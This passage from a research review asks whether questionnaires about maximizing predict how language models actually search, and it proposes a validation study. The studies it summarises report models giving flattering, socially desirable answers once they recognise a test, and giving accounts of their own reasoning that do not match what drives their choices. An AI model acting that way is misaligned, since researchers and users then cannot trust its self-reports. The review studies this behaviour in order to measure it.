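A model might agree that it never settles for second best and then book the first acceptable flight. Noise in the questionnaire or the task can cause this mismatch, but researchers have also found systematic causes. They tested these on personality, values and several kinds of choice, but not on a maximization scale, so everything below about maximization scores is inference.

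### Answers that follow an approved self-image

Social-desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. For example, people tend to underreport unhealthy habits and overstate their height. In early 2025, news outlets including PsyPost reported that language models do something similar on personality tests (Dolan, *Scientists shocked to find AI’s social desirability bias “exceeds typical human standards”*, 2025).

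*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire, varying the number of questions in each conversation from one to 20. The more questions a conversation contains, the more obvious it is that they come from a personality test. As the number rose, GPT-4's answers moved toward the socially desirable end of all five traits, by an average of 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. Its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on a five-point scale. Every model tested shifted to some degree, from 0.18 standard deviations for Llama 2 to 1.06 for GPT-4 between one question and ten.

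Two further results suggest that models answer differently when they recognize the test. When shown five of the questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey shifted its answers to single questions about as much as showing it five questions at once. A habit of agreeing with statements explains at most part of this shift, because rewording every item to mean the opposite reduced it by only about half in GPT-4.

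The researchers told Dolan that the effect was like an average person becoming extremely extroverted, at the 90th percentile. The paper's figure for extraversion, 0.89 standard deviations, would move an average person only to about the 81st percentile, which is still a large change.

It is less clear that the shift moves answers away from the truth. In *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, O'Malley (2026) asked four models to answer health questionnaires as a random member of the public. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers were significantly healthier when the model saw all the items together than when it saw them one at a time. But the one-at-a-time answers described an implausibly unwell public. GPT-4o's anxiety score fell from 13.0 to 7.6 when it saw all the items, while the average in a large German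 sample is about 3. In all 14 cases, the healthier answers were closer to the published average for people. Seeing the complete questionnaire may therefore make a model's answers more realistic as well as more flattering. O'Malley adds that a longer prompt might change the answers for reasons unrelated to evaluation, such as a more clinical tone.

Later models still describe themselves favorably. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports that GPT-5 scored an average of 4.69 out of 5 for conscientiousness, compared with 3.55 for people, and 2.11 for neuroticism, compared with 3.04. But its extraversion score was no higher than people's (3.10 compared with 3.18), although people generally admire extraversion. The scores look more like those of a calm, diligent assistant than those of someone with every popular trait.

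Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 invented people and answered twice as each one, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. On an ordinary rating scale, trying to impress shifted the answers toward the approved end for all 45 combinations of model and trait, by about as much as when people are told to fake. This shows that models can identify the approved answer, but it doesn't show that they give it when asked to be honest. When the models had to compare two equally flattering statements, only four of the 45 shifts were statistically significant.

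Post-training is the most likely source of the bias toward socially desirable answers. Neuroscience News' *AI Tweaks Personality Tests to Appear More Likable* reports that Salecha and colleagues suspect the step in which people pick the responses they prefer. The best evidence comes from *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026), which gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models. Models had more socially desirable scores after this kind of training than before it. Contreras suggests that training may teach a model to describe itself as a helpful assistant without making it act like one.

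The effect on a maximization score would depend on the items. The bias should raise scores on the standards items, which sound like virtues, and lower scores on the difficulty items, where agreeing means admitting a weakness. Suppose a model would otherwise answer 4 to everything on the original 13-item scale, and the bias adds 1.5 points to each of the three standards items and subtracts 1.5 from each of the four difficulty items. The average would be 3.9, just on the satisficing side of the midpoint. On the seven-item Maximizing Tendency Scale, which covers only standards and wanting the best, the same model would score 5.5.

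A model that recognizes the scale could also be biased the other way, because popular accounts associate maximizing with regret and unhappiness. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that models had memorized popular personality and values questionnaires and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. The Maximization Scale is less famous, and Salecha and colleagues expect their result to hold for questionnaires as popular as the Big Five, but perhaps not for traits that appear less often in training data or that people judge less strongly.

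### Answers that depend on how researchers ask

Some models favor one end of a response scale whatever the item says. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) separate this habit from the trait with a simple model of each answer:

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale and θ is the respondent's level of the trait. The value of k is 1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reversed one, and b is the respondent's bias toward high or low numbers. The trait pushes answers to ordinary and reversed items in opposite directions, while the bias pushes them in the same direction.

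People who agree that they worry about things usually disagree that they keep their cool. Among almost 21,000 people, average answers to the ordinary and reversed neuroticism items correlated at −.82. Among 56 language models, the correlation was +.68. Some models favored high numbers and others low ones, regardless of what the item said, so a tendency to give pleasing answers can't easily explain this bias. Across the Big Five traits, Meyer and colleagues attribute 81% to 90% of the variation between models to the bias, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. The ten proprietary models showed less of it than the open ones, but still showed some.

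The problem would be severe for the Maximization Scale, because agreement counts toward maximizing on all 13 items. Two models with a true level of 4 on the seven-point scale would score 5 and 3 if one had a bias of +1 and the other a bias of −1. The first would look like a maximizer and the second like a satisficer. If half of the items described satisficing and the researcher reversed their scores, both models would score 4. The bias would also make the original scale look reliable, since it shifts the answers to every item in the same direction.

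How closely a model's actions match its words also depends on whether it has to choose a side. Mahajan and colleagues studied 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They found a model's stated ranking by asking which of two values it put first, and its revealed ranking by having it choose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas. In some versions, the model could also answer that it had no preference or that the answer depended on the situation.

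| Neutral answers allowed | Match between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| In neither part | Varied widely between models |
| Only when stating values | Much better for most models |
| In both parts | Near zero or negative for many models |

For Llama 3.1 405B, allowing neutral answers in the first part raised the correlation from about .2 to about .7. Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of the stated comparisons got a neutral answer. When a model that would answer neutrally has to choose, many of its answers are close to arbitrary and distort the ranking.

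The researchers dropped neutral answers before ranking the values, and some of the small Mistral models stayed neutral in nearly every dilemma. That left too few choices for a reliable ranking, so the collapse in the last row doesn't mean that models acted against their values.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried putting a model's own stated ranking in its system prompt before the dilemmas. This didn't reliably improve the match between the ranking and the model's choices, and it made the match worse for the Claude models. A questionnaire about one named strategy changed behavior in Kocielnik and colleagues' experiments, but a list of 16 ranked values is much harder to apply to a particular choice.

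The most sensible reply to a question about maximizing is that it depends on what the user wants, and a forced answer would hide that. A model that has to choose between "I keep comparing" and "I take the first acceptable option" might pick either, so we can't predict which way its answer would differ from its behavior. On a rating scale, "it depends" may come out as the midpoint, which would make different models look alike. The model can't abstain completely from a search, as it could from a dilemma, because a search has to end somewhere. But it can ask the user how thorough to be, and a researcher who discards those runs would be left with an unrepresentative set of searches.

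### Reasons that differ from what drives the choice

A model may also be wrong about what influences its choices. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning. The models chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four attributes, such as efficacy and safety, rated low, medium or high, and neither option was better on all four. After choosing, the model named the attribute that had mattered most.

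They then estimated from 400 problems how much weight each attribute carried in a model's choices, using the formula

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

where each d is the number of levels by which option A beats option B on an attribute and each β is the attribute's weight. Suppose safety has a weight of 0.8, efficacy 1.2 and durability 1.0. Drug A is two levels better on safety and one level better on efficacy, and drug B is two levels better on durability. The contributions are 1.6, 1.2 and −2.0, which add up to 0.8, or a 69% chance of choosing A (if β₀ is zero and the fourth attribute is tied). Safety contributes most to that choice, so a model that names efficacy has named the wrong driver.

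The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems, so the choices followed a pattern. The attribute the model named matched the one the weights identified only 61.0% of the time. Some of those matches would be expected by chance, because often only one or two attributes favor the chosen option. By a rough calculation, a model that named one of those at random would match about half the time.

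Some mismatches occur when two attributes contributed almost equally to a choice. In those cases, models named a different attribute from the one identified by the fitted weights 42% of the time, compared with 11% when one attribute clearly contributed more. Freedman and Toni also tested which of the two attributes mattered more in 314 cases of disagreement. Removing the attribute identified by the weights changed the model's choice in 59.2% of the cases, and removing the one the model had named changed it in 36.0%. The named attribute therefore had some influence, but usually less than the one identified by the weights.

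Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, found a larger gap in medical decisions. A model read a patient's details and diagnosed the disease, ruled it out or deferred. In separate conversations, it estimated the probability of disease and reported how bad it considered each kind of mistake. The researchers then worked out which weights on these mistakes would best explain its decisions.

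The right decision depends on how much worse a missed illness is than a false alarm. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of being ill, and missing the illness is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Ruling the illness out has an expected harm of 0.2 × 10 = 2, and diagnosing it has an expected harm of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so, leaving deferral aside, the model should diagnose it. If missing the illness is only twice as bad, ruling it out has an expected harm of 0.4, and the model should do that instead. All the models tended to report that missed illnesses were worse, relative to false alarms, than their decisions implied.

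The table shows how often each model's decision was the one that its reported costs, or the costs fitted to its behavior, would recommend.

| Model | Reported costs | Fitted costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |

The fitted costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to explain the models' decisions. But with three possible decisions, random guessing would be right a third of the time, and the costs that GPT-5 reported with minimal reasoning predicted its decisions less accurately than that. Asking for the costs in a particular patient's case, instead of in general, helped two models slightly but not the other two.

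Neither study involved a search. If the same thing happens in a search, a model might report that it stopped because it had found the best hotel, when the number of pages it had read better explains why it stopped. In Yamin and colleagues' study, the models overstated how bad the more serious-sounding mistake was. Missing a better option may sound more serious than reading three extra pages, in which case a model would claim to maximize more than it does. This prediction rests only on an analogy with medicine.

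### Tasks that reward searching or stopping

A model could also describe its goal accurately and still search very differently from one task to the next. In the eight-option example, the third chooser always wants the highest payoff after costs. That chooser stops at the third option when each look costs 5 points, continues to the fifth when it costs 1, and views all eight when it costs 0.1.

An assistant's instructions, budget and scoring can likewise affect how long it searches. The user's request may already specify when to stop. A limit of ten page views can end a search before the model finds anything good. Extra searching carries no penalty if a test scores only the final answer, but it lowers the score if the test deducts points for slow replies.

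Small changes to a prompt can have large effects on a model's decisions. In Yamin and colleagues' study, models in some settings deferred on almost every patient. They became more decisive when the prompt included a probability of disease, even when it was the model's own estimate from another conversation. When the researchers told the models how much weight to give each kind of mistake, the weights implied by their decisions usually moved toward the target, but GPT-5's moved away from it in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning.

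The content of the work matters too. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, 20 models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task and then had to do the one they chose. The longer version had twice as many items, such as 20 instead of 10, or 160 instead of 80. Three tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, alphabetizing words and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). Each model made 900 choices.

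Models generally took the short version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, even when both needed the same amount of text, so a general tendency to save effort doesn't explain the difference. The gap was larger in more capable models, especially among the nine that always reason before answering (r = .83). But when the researchers gave models free time and a set of tools, the more capable ones used the tools more (r = .65), so they weren't doing less of everything.

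This experiment comes closest to testing maximizing, because the models had to do the work they chose. It still isn't a test of maximizing, because converting 20 temperatures doesn't produce a better answer than converting 10, so a model that chooses 10 hasn't given up the best option. But searching 80 hotel listings is similarly repetitive, and a model might cut that search short even if it would draft 80 slogans to find the best one. All 20 models in the study also avoided requests for product recommendations when they could answer another kind of question, and recommending a product is a typical maximizing task.

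Users normally assign the work, however, so the model can't pick a shorter version. Slama and colleagues found little evidence that models perform worse on tasks whose outcomes they like less. A model's dislike of tedious work might therefore affect which task it chooses, but not how long it searches when told to.

Unlike the other causes, the task can change a model's behavior without changing its questionnaire score. A model with a score of 5 might search less than we would expect from that score when the work is dull or the budget is small, and more when searching uses none of the budget.

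### Which causes do people share?

People have most of the same problems, but to different degrees. The table lists what researchers have tested and which way each cause would probably push a model's maximization score. No one has measured the effects in the last column.

| Cause | In people | Tested in language models on | Probable effect on a maximization score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved self-image | Common | Personality and health questionnaires | Raises standards, lowers difficulty |
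| Bias toward one end of the scale | Small | Personality and risk | Up for some models, down for others |
| No neutral answer | Not compared | Values | Unpredictable |
| Wrong account of what was weighed | Not compared | Drugs, policies, software, diagnosis | Perhaps up |
| Demands of the task | Common | Short and long tasks, diagnosis | None, but changes the search |
| Training in how to describe oneself | No close counterpart | Personality, before and after post-training | Probably raises standards |

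The clearest similarity between people and language models is that both tend to give answers that make them look good. When asked about their standards, a job applicant and an AI assistant both have an obvious approved answer. The situation also affects both. The students Zhu and colleagues studied reported maximizing more in areas they valued, and a person with ten minutes to book a hotel will compare fewer hotels than someone with a free evening.

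Because of post-training, a model's self-description can be less closely tied to its behavior than a person's is. Parents and employers teach people how to talk about themselves, but people also see how they behave, and their friends can correct them. A developer can train a model on examples of how an assistant should describe itself and train its search habits separately, with different data and rewards. Nothing in that process guarantees that the two will agree. An update could make a model describe itself as more thorough without making it search more pages, or teach it to stop sooner without changing its self-description.

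A person rating the statement about checking other radio stations can remember what they did on last week's drive, but a model in a fresh conversation has no memory of its earlier searches unless someone supplies a record. Blandfort and Pawar found that giving models a record of their own behavior improved their predictions only a little, so the missing memory is probably not the main problem.

The comparison of models before and after post-training supports this explanation only for personality scores. Zierahn and colleagues' questionnaire shows that self-descriptions changed. To show that training separates self-description from maximizing, researchers would also have to measure how the same models search before and after post-training.

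## How could a maximization questionnaire be validated on language models?

To validate a maximization questionnaire, researchers need a task in which a model can either take an acceptable option or keep looking for a better one. Several published tasks come close, but nobody has paired them with maximization items, so they provide evidence about the behavior a questionnaire would have to predict but not about whether any questionnaire predicts it.

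### Searching for a job

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had eight open-weight models play an unemployed worker. Each day the worker collects unemployment benefit and receives one job offer. The worker can accept and earn the offered wage every day from then on, or refuse and get a new offer the next day. The prompt gives the benefit, the average and spread of the offers, and the worker's daily chance of dying.

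The best strategy is to accept any offer above the reservation wage, the lowest offer worth accepting. At the reservation wage w*, accepting and waiting are equally good:

w* − b = β / (1 − β) × (average gain from the next offer)

The left side is what the worker gives up today by refusing, where b is the benefit. The average gain is the amount by which the next offer beats w*, counting worse offers as zero. The discount factor, β, is how much a dollar tomorrow is worth today. Suppose the benefit is $100 a day and offers are spread evenly between $100 and $200. A worker with a β of .2 should accept anything above about $110, one with a β of .8 anything above $150, and one with a β of .99 anything above $187. A researcher can therefore infer a worker's patience from which offers the worker accepts.

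Cook and colleagues asked each model about a range of offers and looked for the offer at which it switched from refusing to accepting. Gemma 3, the largest of the eight, nearly always had a clear switching point, while the smallest, Mistral v0.3, accepted almost every offer. The models' average discount factors were mostly between .2 and .8, well below the usual estimates for people. The estimates also depended on the scenario. Compared with a scenario about selling a financial asset, one about looking for a job raised the estimate by .24 for Gemma 3 and .46 for Mistral Small 3.1, but lowered it by .38 for Phi 4.

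The best strategy in this task is itself a threshold rule, so these impatient models aren't necessarily satisficers. In the example, a satisficer who wants at least $150 accepts exactly the same offers as an income maximizer with a β of .8. The prompt also tells the model to maximize its lifetime income, so the task tests how well a model pursues that goal, not whether it would adopt it unprompted.

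Changing the conditions is more revealing. In theory, the reservation wage should rise when offers are more spread out, because the worker can refuse bad offers and wait for a very good one. It should fall when death is more likely. Gemma 3's threshold rose by about 30 when the average offer rose by one standard deviation, and by 26 when the benefit did. It rose by only 5 for the same increase in spread, and the chance of dying made no detectable difference. Spread hardly affected the thresholds of most other models. This looks more like setting a threshold near the typical offer than calculating it carefully, although a very impatient maximizer would also react weakly.

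### Leaving a source that has failed

Some agents have the opposite problem and don't stop when they should. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave seven agents factual questions, a search tool and a limit of eight actions. In some runs, the tool failed and returned irrelevant paragraphs. The researchers also asked the models whether the latest result was useful. They asked in a copy of the conversation so the question couldn't influence the search.

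The agents called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on one of 284 questions. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 of the 284 right, since it could often answer from memory.

An agent that has seen more useless results has also been searching longer, so an agent that simply stops late could appear to be responding to the evidence. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared decisions at the same step. If an agent that has seen five results answers 30% of the time when all five were useless, and 10% of the time when an earlier one was useful, its score is +.20. An agent whose decision to stop depends only on the number of steps scores zero. The four open models that the researchers tested most thoroughly scored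 between −.11 and −.02, so a run of useless results didn't make them more likely to stop. All four scored clearly above zero only when the researchers' software forced an answer after five useless results.

Telling the smaller models about the limit made them answer, but mostly on the last action allowed. Doubling the limit from 8 actions to 16 moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth.

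An agent that uses every action in this task isn't necessarily a maximizer, because a satisficer that has found nothing acceptable would also continue. Each question has one right answer, so the agent never has to choose between a good answer and the chance of a better one. The result still matters for studies that count searches, because the count may reflect the deadline more than the model's standards.

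### Choosing among options on display

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared the choices of 20 models with those of an ideal chooser who always takes the gamble with the higher expected payoff. Among the best-known models, those trained to reason before answering, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, chose very similarly to the ideal chooser (correlations of .86 to 1), while conversational models such as GPT-4.1 were much less similar (below .5). The correlation for 360 people was only .14, probably because the researchers picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected payoff. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for most of the difference between models.

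The reasoning models were maximizers in the economist's sense, but both gambles were in the prompt, so the models didn't have to search for options. A model that can calculate which of two gambles is better may still open only two hotel listings when it has to search for a hotel.

Better reasoning may also improve a model's search less than its final choice. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues gave models a fixed number of presses on any of four buttons in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026). One button showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and the model then had to name the unusual one. In eight models, extended reasoning reduced losses from drawing the wrong conclusion by 10.9 percentage points, but losses from pressing uninformative buttons by only 3.0. A validation study should therefore score the search and the final choice separately.

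With realistic products, it can also be unclear which option is best. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between hotels. In the main set of choices, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. GPT-5.4 may have given more weight to price, so its lower average doesn't show that it settled for worse hotels. Five small or older models chose whichever hotel came first 88% to 100% of the time, even after Kireyev swapped the order, so in a search task they would look like satisficers who accept anything.

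A similar ambiguity affects *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which AI agents bought meals and services for customers. The researchers told the agents to find the lowest price that met all the customer's requirements, but the agents accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time. The researchers call this satisficing. However, their related test of list order used three identical businesses, and a maximizer loses nothing by taking the first of several equally good proposals. The number of businesses contacted is a better measure of search. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the available businesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but contacting more businesses didn't lead to better purchases.

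### Why the cost of searching has to vary

For the earlier example with eight options, the table compares the chooser who wants the highest payoff after costs, a satisficer whose threshold stays at 75, and someone who always looks at every option.

| Cost of each look | Highest payoff after costs | Satisficer | Looks at everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 3 options | 3 options | 8 options |
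| 1 point | 5 options | 3 options | 8 options |
| 0.1 points | 8 options | 3 options | 8 options |

With a search penalty of 5 points, the payoff maximizer behaves like the satisficer, and with a penalty of 0.1 points it behaves like the person who looks at everything. Distinguishing the three requires comparing their behavior across all the penalties. Even that may not be enough, because Simon's satisficers raise their thresholds when good options are easy to find, and a satisficer whose threshold rises as the penalty falls could match the payoff maximizer.

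*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) used a game that would suit this kind of test. A model chooses between baskets of prizes and can spend points, usually 2 each time, to uncover information about their contents. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually chose without uncovering anything and earned about 147 points, while GPT-4o Mini often uncovered a great deal and earned about 143. Choosing at random would earn an expected 150 points, and people earned about 161. These models are now old, but the result shows why counting searches isn't enough, since GPT-4o Mini earned the least despite searching the most.

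A model can also stop at the wrong point because it doesn't know what it might find. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) describes a game in which one of three boxes contains a prize, and the prize shrinks each time the model checks a box. Suppose the boxes' chances of containing the prize are 60%, 30% and 10%. If each check leaves half the prize, the model should choose the most likely box immediately, but if each check leaves 80%, it should check a box before choosing. Qwen3-8B followed the best strategy in 94% of games when the prompt included the chances, but in only 23% when it didn't. If the prompt leaves them out, a researcher could easily mistake the model's ignorance for a lack of interest in the best option.

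### A proposed validation study

The following design is a proposal, not a study anyone has run. Its parts come from published methods.

The first step is to write items about named tasks, because specific items have predicted models' behavior better than broad ones, at least within a conversation. The goal of getting the best option and the search through alternatives need separate items, because a maximizer in Cheek and Schwartz's two-component model has both. The table gives examples for a hotel-booking task. The hotels would differ only in price, so it would be clear which one is best.

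| What the item is about | Item | What the researcher measures |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "When several hotels meet a user's requirements, I try to book the cheapest." | How much more the model pays than the lowest available price |
| Search | "After I find a hotel that meets the user's requirements, I keep opening listings." | Listings opened after the first acceptable one |
| Search, reversed | "I book the first hotel I find that meets the user's requirements." | The same count |

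In some runs, the booking site would let the model sort hotels by price. A model that sorts the list and books the first result has a maximizer's goal but hardly searches, like a shopper who buys the camera a magazine ranks first. Without the sorting tool, the model would have to open listings to find a low price.

The second step is to word half the items in reverse and write a scenario version of each item. Reversed items keep a model's preference for high or low numbers from being mistaken for maximizing. A scenario item would describe a booking in progress and ask what the model would do next. Contreras found that models' scores on agreement and scenario items were unrelated, so the researcher should check that scores on the two versions correlate before using either to predict anything.

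The third step is to put the questionnaire and the tasks in separate conversations. Each model would answer the items many times. A smaller set of runs could put both in one conversation to measure how much the questions change the model's search. A further test could use Zhang and colleagues' method. Partway through a booking, the researcher could copy the conversation, ask the model in the copy whether it intends to open another listing, and then let the original continue undisturbed.

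The fourth step is to use several tasks, each with several search costs. Besides booking hotels, a model could collect quotes from suppliers or try different versions of a program to make it run faster. The user's request would state what is acceptable without asking for the best option or a quick answer, since either would tell the model when to stop. The prompt would include the cost of checking each option and the range of likely results, so every model has the information Qwen3-8B needed. The researcher would also shuffle the options and vary the maximum number of actions, to detect models that take the first option or stop only when they run out of actions.

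The fifth step is to check that each model can both maximize and satisfice when told to. The researcher would ask the model to find the cheapest acceptable hotel in some runs and to book the first acceptable one in others. The main analysis would exclude any model that fails either test in more than, say, 10% of runs, because its usual behavior may reflect a lack of skill. These runs also provide a scale for scoring the runs in which the user doesn't say how to search. If a model opens 3 listings when told to stop early, 20 when told to find the cheapest, and 8 when given neither instruction, its search score is (8 − 3) / (20 − 3), or .29.

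The sixth step is to decide on the analysis before collecting the main data. The most important result would be the correlation across models between scores on the search items and search scores averaged over the tasks. The researcher would also specify how to handle refusals, which models to exclude and how large a difference in search would matter to a user. Zhang and colleagues' experience shows why a pilot study should come first. Their original measure of stopping did not separate evidence from elapsed time, so they defined a new one after seeing some results and tested it again on 300 new questions. A maximization study could likewise hold back one task and some newly released models for such a test.

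The analysis would also need to compare the questionnaire with simpler predictors, such as a model's size, its release date and whether it reasons before answering. Ge and colleagues' results make the last comparison especially important, because a questionnaire might predict search only by identifying reasoning models, which anyone can do from the product description. Another comparison would use a different model's prediction of how AI assistants search, because Blandfort and Pawar found that models often predict each other as accurately as they predict themselves.

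### How many models would it take?

Many of the studies that compare models use around 25 of them. With n models, a correlation is significant at the 5% level if it reaches

r = t / √(t² + n − 2)

where t is 2.07 for 25 models. This gives 2.07 / √(4.28 + 23), or about .40. An observed correlation of exactly .40 would still be compatible with a true one anywhere from about .01 to .69.

If the true correlation is .40, a study of 25 models has only about an even chance of finding a significant result. If it is .20, the chance is about 16%. A significant positive result would then make the questionnaire look much more valid than it is, because a correlation must reach at least .40, twice the true value, to be significant in a sample this small.

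The number of independent cases needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .20 is approximately

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh(.20))² + 3 ≈ 194

where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. Testing 194 models is possible, since Zierahn and colleagues gave a personality questionnaire to 244. But searches cost far more to run than questionnaires, and many available models are versions of one another. Two versions with the same training data may search alike and describe themselves alike, so they count as fewer than two independent cases. How much this matters depends on the behavior. In Kireyev's study, models from the same company were no more alike in their preferences for hotel chains than models from different companies.

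Running 25 models many times doesn't solve the problem. Kocielnik and colleagues tested each model in about 54 combinations of settings, which for 25 models would produce 1,350 pairs of scores. If a researcher treated these as independent, a correlation of just .05 would be significant. But suppose 90% of the variation in both questionnaire scores and search scores comes from differences between models. By a standard approximation, the 1,350 pairs would contain about as much information as

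1,350 / (1 + 53 × .9 × .9) ≈ 31

independent cases. This assumption is plausible for at least some tasks, because Molinaro and colleagues found little variation between repeated runs of the same model. Personas may not create enough variation in behavior either. In Cook and colleagues' job search, they explained at most about 6% of the variation in models' responses.

Repeated runs are still worthwhile because they make each model's average more reliable. If a single run has a reliability of .50, the average of ten runs has a reliability of about .91. With a perfectly reliable questionnaire and a true correlation of .40, using ten runs instead of one would raise the expected correlation from .28 to .38. Beyond that, more runs add little, and the researcher needs more models.

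A researcher can also use runs of one model to test whether it searches more in the situations where it says it will. This requires varying the situation, for example by asking the model about 50 kinds of purchase and then giving it all 50 to make. A positive result might not hold for any other model.

### Which results would count for or against the scale?

The strongest support would be a clear positive correlation between scores on the search items and observed search, with the questionnaire and the tasks given in separate conversations. The correlation should appear in most of the tasks, including the one kept in reserve, and remain after the researcher accounts for model size, release date and reasoning. The difference in search should also be large enough for a user to notice. For example, if models that scored in the top third on the questionnaire opened 12 extra listings and those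 in the bottom third opened four, a user could choose between them on that basis.

Calling the questionnaire a maximization scale, and not just a search questionnaire, would require more evidence. Models with high scores on both the goal and search items should continue past acceptable options, especially when looking takes little effort, and should end up with better ones. Models with high scores only on the goal items should use the sorting tool when they have it. If the search items predicted search but the goal items predicted nothing, as in Rim and colleagues' card game with people, researchers could keep the search items and drop the claim that the questionnaire measures maximizing.

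If models agreed with both "I keep opening listings" and "I book the first hotel I find," the scores would mostly measure a tendency to agree with statements, and this would be apparent before any model did a task. The scale would also fail for practical purposes if it predicted models' search behavior only when their questionnaire answers were still in the conversation, or if another model's general description of AI assistants predicted that behavior just as well.

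A correlation near zero would count against the scale only if the study were large enough. If a study of 194 independent models found a correlation of zero, the result would be compatible with true values from about −.14 to .14, and the questionnaire would be of little use for choosing between models. With 25 models, the range would be about −.40 to .40. This wider range includes the .32 correlation between search items and card draws in Rim and colleagues' study, so the questionnaire could work as well for models as it did for those students and still appear to fail.
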